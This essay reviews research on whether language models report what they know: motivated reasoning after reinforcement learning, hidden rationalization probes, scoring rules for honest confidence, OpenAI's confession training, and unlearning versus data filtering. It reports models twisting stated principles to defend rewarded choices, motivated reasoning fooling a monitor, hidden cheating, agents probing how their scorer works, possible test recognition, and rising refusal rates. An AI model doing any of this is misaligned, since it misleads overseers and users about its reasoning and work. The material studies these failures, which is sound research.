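Many models write out a chain of thought, text in which they work through a problem before they answer. Training can affect this reasoning as well as the answer. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used reinforcement learning to train copies of Llama 3 8B. Some copies chose between a safe option and a risky one, and others between a payoff now and a larger one later. Each of these copies earned reward for always choosing the same kind of option. Another copy earned reward for complying with harmful requests. The researchers then gave each copy new questions, along with written principles that called for the opposite behaviour.

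As training went on, the models followed the principles less often and increasingly distorted them in their reasoning to fit the choice that training had rewarded. In one example, the principles were to seek the greatest long-term benefit, but the model took the immediate payoff and played down the larger, later one, reasoning that it might not need the larger payoff in a year. Copies trained towards caution and copies trained towards risk each justified the choices they had been trained to make, so the reasons seem to have come from the training rather than from the merits of each case.

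Howe and Carroll distinguish such motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, in which the text doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. A model with motivated reasoning may write down exactly what it is thinking, but its thinking is biased towards a conclusion. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to showing distortion, because the bias affects the reasoning and not just the final report. But it doesn't show that the model's world model is distorted. The researchers did not test whether the copies had become worse at estimating the payoffs, and a model can estimate a payoff correctly and then argue that it doesn't matter.

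Howe and Carroll did not measure knowledge separately either. The evidence that the model knew the principles is that they were in the prompt and that it had followed them more often earlier in training. A larger model rated how motivated the reasoning was on a five-point scale. One of the researchers also rated 50 examples by hand, and 46 of those ratings were within one point of the larger model's. Each experiment ran only once, on one small model, with about 60 test questions. Howe and Carroll also found that motivated reasoning sometimes led a small monitoring model to approve answers it would otherwise have rejected.

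*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) describes a way to look inside the network for the real reason behind a model's answer. The researchers give a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favours one option, and keep the cases where its reasoning never mentions the hint. They then train probes to predict the hinted option from the activations at the end of the reasoning. A successful probe shows that the network carried information its reasoning left out, but the hint may not have decided the answer, so the researchers also train probes to detect whether it did.

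### What counts as a model's belief

These results assume that something in a model counts as its belief. Some critics, including Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, deny that AI systems have beliefs in any meaningful sense. If they are right, a model cannot lie, because lying requires contradicting one's own belief. Ren and colleagues answer that models represent facts and use them across many questions, citing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the game board among other examples. They also found that larger models passed their consistency checks more often.

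A more practical objection is that different methods may find different beliefs in the same model. Liang and colleagues used the probability of the first word in a reply, Ren and colleagues used repeated answers to neutral questions, and other researchers use probes. The first two methods rely on the model's output, which training also shapes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints a comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning. Before training, its probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated, so about 70% of the answers it gave a probability of 0.7 were right. They were less well calibrated afterwards. A change in first-word probabilities may therefore reflect a change in what the model knows, or only a change in how it answers multiple-choice questions.

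Asking a model questions without pressure doesn't always reveal what it believes. If training has taught a model to deny a fact it knows whenever it is asked about it, directly or indirectly, MASK would count the denial as the model's belief and score the model as honest but inaccurate. Consistency checks exclude answers that vary at random, but not a consistent false report. Richens and colleagues' method of extracting a world model from an agent's choices has the same limitation.

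Such measurements are therefore much better at finding concealment than at ruling it out. If a model gives the correct poverty rate when asked neutrally but a false one in a press statement, the correct rate was available to it but did not determine what it said. This is true whether or not the model believes anything in the human sense. If it gives the same wrong figure everywhere, the experiment does not show whether it is ignorant, has a distorted model or is consistently concealing the right one.

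### When guessing pays

A model may misreport how sure it is even when it has no reason to deceive. Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

The model presumably hadn't learned the date. Kalai and colleagues prove that such errors should be common after pretraining, even if the training text contains no mistakes. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't learned. Roughly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a well-calibrated model that has only been through pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

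That explains why the model doesn't know the answer, but not why it fails to say so. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how tests are graded. On most tests, a correct answer scores 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If the model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* points on average, which is better than "I don't know" whenever *p* is above zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who train and select models to do well on such tests will favour those that guess.

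They propose to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the rule in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is above *t*. With *t* at 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 from answering, so it does better to say that it doesn't know. With *t* at 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and the same model expects 0.4 and should answer.

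This makes "I don't know" worthwhile, but the reader learns only whether the model's confidence is above or below *t*. The model also needs a usable estimate of *p*. Earlier work suggests that models often have one, since both their answers and their activations contain signals of how likely they are to be right. If so, a model that guesses has an estimate of its own uncertainty but doesn't report it.

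### A score that rewards the true probability

A grader can also ask an agent for the probability that a statement is true. A scoring rule is proper if the agent gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it really assigns. The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. An agent that reports a probability *q* loses (1 − *q*)² if the statement is true and *q*² if it is false.

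Suppose the agent thinks a statement is true with probability 0.7. If it reports 0.7, its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it claims certainty, its expected loss is 0.30, and if it hedges with 0.5, it is 0.25. In general, an agent that holds probability *p* and reports *q* has an expected loss of

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

It is easy to design a rule that looks sensible but isn't proper. Wen and colleagues paid people to judge programs. A correct judgement made with full confidence earned $9, and an incorrect one earned $1. At 75% confidence the payments were $4 and $2, and answering "unsure" earned $2. An evaluator with no idea which judgement was right would expect $5 from claiming certainty, $3 from claiming 75% confidence and $2 from truthfully answering "unsure". The researchers knew the rule wasn't proper but wanted to discourage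 people from answering "unsure", and they warned readers not to treat the evaluators' stated confidence as true probabilities.

The Brier score also gives an agent a reason to learn. An agent that knows only that 70% of a set of statements are true does best to report 0.7 for each, and loses 0.21 on average. If it finds out which ones are true, it loses nothing, so it gains an average of 0.21 per statement even if it has no other use for the information. So a proper scoring rule supports both Turner's claim about learning and the hope for honest reports, on any question where somebody can eventually establish the answer.

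But the agent's best report is the probability that the *scorer* will mark the statement true. After a model was trained with the general reward, Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted about 70% of its wrong answers. Suppose an agent knows that its answer is wrong, but its Brier score depends on whether such evaluators accept it. Honestly reporting a probability of 0 gives an average loss of 0.7, while reporting 0.7 gives a loss of only 0.21. The scoring rule therefore rewards the agent for accurately modelling the evaluators' mistakes. In the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, the training labels rewarded the human simulator in the same way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had tried to learn how their scorer worked.

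A proper score also stops being proper when the report affects some other reward. For example, a shop assistant might be scored on its probability that a phone has 5G, but also earn a bonus of 0.2 × *q* because confident answers please customers. Its best report is now *p* + 0.1, so if it holds a probability of 0.7, it will report 0.8. If the bonus is large enough, it will claim to be certain whatever it believes.

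### Training models to report honestly

A direct response is to add a proper score for stated confidence to the reward for correct answers. The correctness reward is still needed, because a model scored only on calibration could give an answer it knows to be wrong, report a confidence of 0 and get a perfect Brier score. In 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed giving the model 1 point for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier loss on its stated confidence. If the answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports *p*, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This is 0.49 for an answer that is 70% likely, 0.04 for one that is 20% likely and 0 for one the model knows to be wrong. The best policy is therefore to give the most likely answer and state its true probability. In their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while the combined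 reward improved it without reducing accuracy. The method needs a grader that can tell whether an answer is correct, so it helps least where overseers have trouble checking answers.

OpenAI's 2025 work on "confessions" addresses the conflict between honesty and other rewards. After the model answers, it writes a second text describing any instructions it broke or shortcuts it took. A separate reward depends only on how honest that text is, and the text doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. If a model gets 1 point by cheating on a task and can get another for an honest confession, it ends up with 2 points if it confesses and 1 if it denies the cheating. Under a single reward, it might have got nothing if it admitted the cheating. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 this way and reported that the model often admitted misbehaviour that its main answer had hidden, and that the training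 modestly improved its confessions.

Confessions don't discourage cheating, since the model keeps the reward for it. They also can't include mistakes the model hasn't noticed, so if the model believes a false answer, its confession won't mention the error. The honesty reward still depends on a judge, and if the judge can't detect a false denial, denying earns as much reward as confessing. OpenAI hopes that telling the truth will usually be easier for the model than inventing a consistent story.

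Both methods reward honesty in one particular kind of report. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tests whether rewarding good conduct in general also makes models more honest in situations the training didn't cover. The researchers wrote conversations to test 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness about uncertainty and willingness to accept correction. In one, a user asks whether a medical study the model cited earlier is real, and the model should withdraw the claim if it can't verify it. Each conversation comes with criteria for grading the reply. The researchers used these conversations for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning and compared that model with one that received only the standard training.

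The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations outside its training data and significantly worse on three. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It improved on MASK and on another test of deception, DeceptionBench. The rewards seem to explain the improvement, because a model trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness did not improve significantly on the ten evaluations the researchers compared. In a further experiment, a model trained only on conversations about health improved on 17 of 19 evaluations on other subjects. One of these tested for deception in the chain of thought, and the model's score for avoiding deception rose from 0.595 to 0.663.

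These results are encouraging, and they come from more recent models than the other experiments. They also show that reinforcement learning doesn't have to make reports less honest, the way it did for Liang and colleagues' shop assistant. But few of these evaluations separate what a model knows from what it says, the way MASK does, so a higher score might reflect better knowledge, more honesty or greater caution.

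The new model was certainly more cautious, refusing 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary one, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. A refusal is not a lie under MASK's rules, so a model can reduce its lying rate by declining to answer. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the models only on questions that both had answered, and the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

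The new model might also have learned to recognise tests and behave better in them. To check this, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked at 16 evaluations built from real users' conversations. The model improved on 14 of them, but by only 3.6 points on average, and they accept that they haven't ruled out test recognition. Their reward also still depends on a grader that applies written criteria to a reply. The reward can penalise an invented citation if the grader detects it, but it gives the model no direct reason to admit something the grader can't check.

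## When the overseer disapproves of the knowledge itself

In most of the experiments so far, reward depended on what a model said or did, but the last step of the 2019 exchange raised the possibility of an overseer who would rather the agent did not know something at all. This overseer needs a way to find out what the agent has learned, such as a log of the files it opened. The agent then has to weigh how useful a fact is against the risk that somebody discovers the agent knows it.

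### A penalty for looking

Take again the firm whose product is faulty with probability 0.3, and for which finding out before shipping is worth 6. Suppose a manager objects to inspections and deducts 8 from the agent's reward if he discovers one. If he discovers an inspection with probability *q*, inspecting changes the agent's expected reward by

6 − 8*q*,

which is positive only while *q* is below 0.75. At *q* = 0.5 the agent gains 2 by inspecting. At *q* = 0.9 it loses 1.2, so it does better to ship everything unexamined.

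Good's theorem no longer applies, because an agent that inspects a product and then ships it whatever it finds gets 8*q* less reward on average than one that never inspects it.

An overseer who penalises only the agent's behaviour can make a fact useless to the agent but, since Good's theorem still applies, can't give it a reason to avoid learning the fact. Suppose the manager doesn't mind inspections but deducts 8 whenever the agent holds a product back. An agent that inspects will ship the sound products and hold back the faulty ones, since losing 8 is better than losing 20. It expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 8 = 4.6, which is 3.6 more than it gets by shipping everything. If the deduction were above 20, the agent would ship everything whatever the inspection showed, so the inspection would be worth nothing.

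Using a fact often reveals that the agent knows it. An agent that never inspects ships everything, while one that inspects holds back the faulty products, on average three in ten. The chance that none of ten products is faulty is only 3%, so a manager who watches what leaves the warehouse will nearly always find out that the agent inspects. The agent could hide this by shipping the faulty products too, but then it would gain nothing from inspecting.

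### People who choose not to look

Economists have studied people in a similar position, although the disapproval they avoid may be their own. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) describes an experiment in which one participant, the dictator, chose between two ways of paying herself and a stranger. Option A paid her $6 and option B paid her $5. In the basic version, she knew that A would give the stranger $1 and B would give him $5, and 74% of dictators chose B. In another version, A and B were equally likely to be the better option for the stranger, and the dictator could click a button to find out which, for free.

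*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 44% of dictators didn't click, and 86% of them took the $6. Among the dictators who clicked and found that A would hurt the stranger, only 25% took it. At these rates, about half the dictators whose interests conflicted with the stranger's would take the $6, compared with 26% in the basic version.

A dictator who cared only about the two payments would have no reason to avoid the button. But suppose a dictator would feel guilty about knowingly taking a dollar at the stranger's expense, and the guilt would outweigh the dollar. If she clicks, she gets $6 half the time and $5 the other half, an average of $5.50. If she doesn't click, she takes A, gets $6 and never learns whether she hurt the stranger. Clicking therefore costs her 50 cents on average. Once she learns that A hurts the stranger, she can no longer take it without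 guilt, so Good's proof fails for her as it does for the agent with the hostile manager.

Dana and colleagues concluded that many subjects behaved fairly mainly because they disliked appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment on the experiment, confirmed the result with a double-blind design. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, collected 14 studies that used the same kind of game and found that 45% of 3,332 participants had stayed ignorant. The share ranged from 16% to 73%. It fell when fairness cost the dictator less. In one study it also fell sharply when participants had to actively choose whether to look, but studies of Norwegian participants and of donations found no effect.

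But not everyone who fails to look is avoiding guilt. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, added a version in which the dictator's own payment went to a third person. Dictators could no longer gain by being selfish, so they didn't need ignorance as an excuse, but many still didn't look. From 4,626 participants, they estimated that concern for one's image explained at most 19% to 34% of the ignorance in the original game. The rest may come from laziness, inattention, confusion or a dislike of choosing between other people's interests. If the same share applied to the 45% in the review, at most about 9 to 15 people in a hundred would be staying ignorant to protect their image.

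People also distort what they believe. Spiekermann describes an experiment by James Konow in which pairs of people each filled ten envelopes, but one of the two received an arbitrarily higher credit per envelope. That person then divided the pair's total earnings and kept 59% on average. Konow then asked these dividers to split money between two strangers who had been in the same positions. They had nothing to gain, but on average they still gave more to the stranger with the higher credit, whereas people who had never divided money for themselves split it equally. Some of the dividers had apparently come to believe that the higher credit deserved more, though they may only have sympathised with the stranger who had been in their own position.

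### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argued that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Someone who believes a false story doesn't show the signs of a conscious lie, avoids the mental effort of lying, and may face less retribution if the truth comes out. In the sum at the start of this reference, self-deception would lower *c*, the expected cost of hiding a fact. But a person who no longer knows the fact also loses *a*, the benefit of using it.

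Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, accepted the theory only where an audience can detect lies. He reserved the term "self-deception" for a mind that holds both an accurate and an inaccurate version of something, in which the part with the accurate version controls what the other part receives. He argued that an organism without such an audience does better to keep its beliefs accurate and change the rule by which it acts on them.

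Pinker gave the example of someone who reads a thermometer every morning and dresses too warmly. She could adjust the thermometer to show 70°F when it is really 65°F, and she would dress correctly. But she also uses the thermometer to decide when to bring in her plants, and one night it will show 35°F when it is really 30°F, and the plants will die. She would do better to leave the thermometer alone and put on her sweater at a lower temperature. Pinker added that if only one decision depends on a piece of information, the mind may not need to represent it separately.

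His argument applies equally to a trained network whose overseer penalises it for stating a fact. Training can change how the network turns the fact into answers without affecting the other tasks that use it, whereas replacing the fact with a false version would reduce the reward from all of them. Distorting the fact becomes a better way to avoid the penalty when the network can't avoid revealing it, or when the overseer can detect the knowledge directly.

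Other commentators disputed the theory itself. Bandura (2011), in *Self-deception*, objected that people cannot make themselves believe something while knowing that it is false. He wanted to reserve the term "self-deception" for people who avoid unwelcome information, as the dictators who didn't click may have done, and to call the selective use of evidence "self-bias". McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, in *Protesting too much*, argued that people often notice a gap between what self-deceivers say and what they think, which suggests that some self-deceivers haven't fully changed their beliefs. They also complained that the theory ignores how bad people feel about lying and whether listeners find self-deceivers credible.

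Harnad (2011) asked why unconscious robots would bother to misinform themselves to misinform others more effectively. Pinker's condition suggests that a robot would gain from misinforming itself if its audience could detect accurate information inside it and penalised it for having that information. This applies whether or not the robot is conscious.

### Rules against an inference

The commenter's example of an overseer who prefers less accuracy came from work on algorithmic bias, where a fairness rule may forbid a program from using certain facts about people or drawing certain conclusions about them.

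The simplest rule is to forbid an input. A lender might delete each applicant's ethnic group from its records before training a program to predict who will repay. This often changes little, because the remaining data are correlated with the deleted fact. Suppose a city has two ethnic groups of equal size, with 80% of one living in the north and 80% of the other in the south. Anyone who knows an applicant's address can then guess the group correctly 80% of the time. With three clues of this quality, each independent of the others within a group, guessing the group that most of the clues point to is right 90% of the time, and with five clues, 94%.

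The program doesn't have to make this guess explicitly. If the two groups repay at different rates, for whatever reason, training will strengthen its response to clues that distinguish them. In Everitt and colleagues' university example, predictions also differed by race, although the program saw only gender and high school.

A stricter rule requires that the program's predictions carry no information about the group. Suppose 90% of people in the north repay and 50% in the south do, regardless of group. A program that knows only the address and reports these probabilities has an average Brier loss of 0.17. But any prediction that varies with the address reveals something about the group. To obey the rule, the program has to report 70% for everybody, which raises its loss to 0.21.

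Better information would not entirely remove the loss of accuracy. In this example, 82% of the first group and 58% of the second repay. Even a program that could predict perfectly who will repay would have to make errors if it were required to predict repayment for the same share *t* of each group. It would be wrong about at least |0.82 − *t*| of the first group and |*t* − 0.58| of the second. These add up to at least 0.24 for any *t*, so the program must be wrong about at least 12% of people overall. This calculation treats the repayment records as correct. If past discrimination has shaped them, some of the accuracy lost under the rule was accuracy in predicting the results of discrimination.

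Developers who want predictions that ignore a person's group usually need to know that group, at least during training, so that they can find and correct for proxies for it. Deleting this information makes that harder. The same may be true when an agent examines its own conduct, since it can't tell which of its choices indirectly reflect a fact it has never learned.

### Training a model to unlearn

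A language model has often learned a fact before anyone objects to the model knowing it. Developers may then try machine unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as knowledge that could help somebody make a weapon. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, asked whether such methods remove knowledge or only make it harder to access.

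They used a strict definition of removal. Suppose governments had founded the World Health Organization in 1949 instead of 1948, and the training text had said so. If unlearning has removed the date, the model's weights should be the same in both cases, apart from the random variation that occurs in any training. In mathematical terms, the weights after unlearning must share no information with the answer. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge.

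To test for hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger chose facts that don't help in guessing one another and applied unlearning to a model for all of them. They then retrained the model on some of the facts and tested it on the others. The retraining didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so a model that answered them well must still have had the answers in its weights. For facts from pretraining, models put through any of the three main unlearning methods tested reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. One of those methods trained the model on wrong answers.

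The figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge remained, because the questions were multiple-choice and guessing among four options gives 25%. If the original model scored 60% and the retrained one scored 88% of that, or about 53%, the retrained model would have kept about 79% of the original's advantage over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge. The method that used wrong answers, the closest of the three to deliberate distortion, also left most of the right answers in place.

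The results were different for facts the model had learned late. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays of invented people after pretraining, then applied the same unlearning methods. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, not far from what guessing would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that late training makes more superficial changes, which are easier to reverse, but they tried only one set of such facts.

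Failing to recover knowledge from a model doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, since the model might hide each fact in a different way, so exposing some facts would not expose the rest. Deeb and Roger also note that probes can find little in a model even when people can still recover its knowledge, so penalising internal signs of a belief may hide the belief rather than change it.

### Leaving facts out of the training data

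Developers can instead keep a model from learning the facts at all. Deeb and Roger considered this impractical because it requires filtering an enormous amount of text and repeating pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried it with models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They removed text about biology that could also be used to cause harm, then tested the models with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training, but the models did no worse on subjects unrelated to biology.

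O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models for up to 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards added after training. This test was in one respect harder than Deeb and Roger's, because the text could teach a model the facts anew as well as bring out hidden knowledge.

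Further training on ordinary text unrelated to biology quickly undid safeguards that suppressed the knowledge in a model trained on unfiltered text, but it did not change what the filtered models knew. A developer who adapts a model for an unrelated purpose could therefore restore suppressed knowledge by accident.

The researchers also tried to teach false beliefs by having another model rewrite the biology papers with errors and mixing the results into the training data. This made models slightly slower to learn the real facts during later retraining, but it worked no better overall than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers taught the models enough about the style of the subject to guess better on the tests, and that errors introduced one document at a time didn't add up to a coherent false belief. Anthropic had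 reported some success with a similar method, so this failure doesn't show that the approach can't work. But it suggests that penalising a true belief isn't enough to replace it with a false one.

These models were small, had not been trained as assistants, and were weaker than other open models of their size. The measurements were also imperfect. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of the main test, so the researchers built harder versions. They cite a separate study by Lee and colleagues that reached similar conclusions about filtering with even smaller models.

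### A model that does not know, or one that acts as if it did not

A filtered model lacks the facts, but it can use them if somebody supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Safeguards that disrupt a model's processing of dangerous subjects prevented this and worked well combined with filtering, but no model withstood retraining and supplied passages together. An assistant that can search the web may therefore soon obtain the facts that filtering removed. If a fact helps with its task, the assistant also has a reason to look for it, as Turner would have predicted.

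An agent may also be able to infer a missing fact from other facts it knows. Deeb and Roger's definition excludes facts that can be inferred this way, and the fairness example shows that a few indirect clues can be enough. To keep a capable agent from reaching one conclusion, developers might have to remove much of the evidence for it, including evidence the agent needs for legitimate work.

Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies from 2025 in which models trained without toxic and other harmful text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. One explanation is that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this applies to tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful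 requests, which don't depend on precise information. Scientific facts, however, come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents can remove the facts.

Neither line of research shows a model avoiding knowledge because somebody disapproved of it. Developers withheld text from the filtered models, but training did not penalise those models for what they knew. Unlearning does apply pressure against knowledge a model already has, and it usually suppressed that knowledge. We would expect this from Pinker's argument, because suppressing an answer leaves the knowledge available for other uses. The commenter's idea that disapproval could make a machine's own model less accurate therefore has some support from experiments on people, but not yet from these experiments on language models.

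The overseer's choice depends partly on who controls the model. If developers publish a model's weights, anyone can retrain it and easily recover knowledge that it merely suppresses. If they keep the weights private, they can monitor how the model is used and let it retain knowledge that doctors and researchers need. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers of private models could instead leave dangerous facts out of the weights and store them in a separate database that the model can access only for users the developer trusts.
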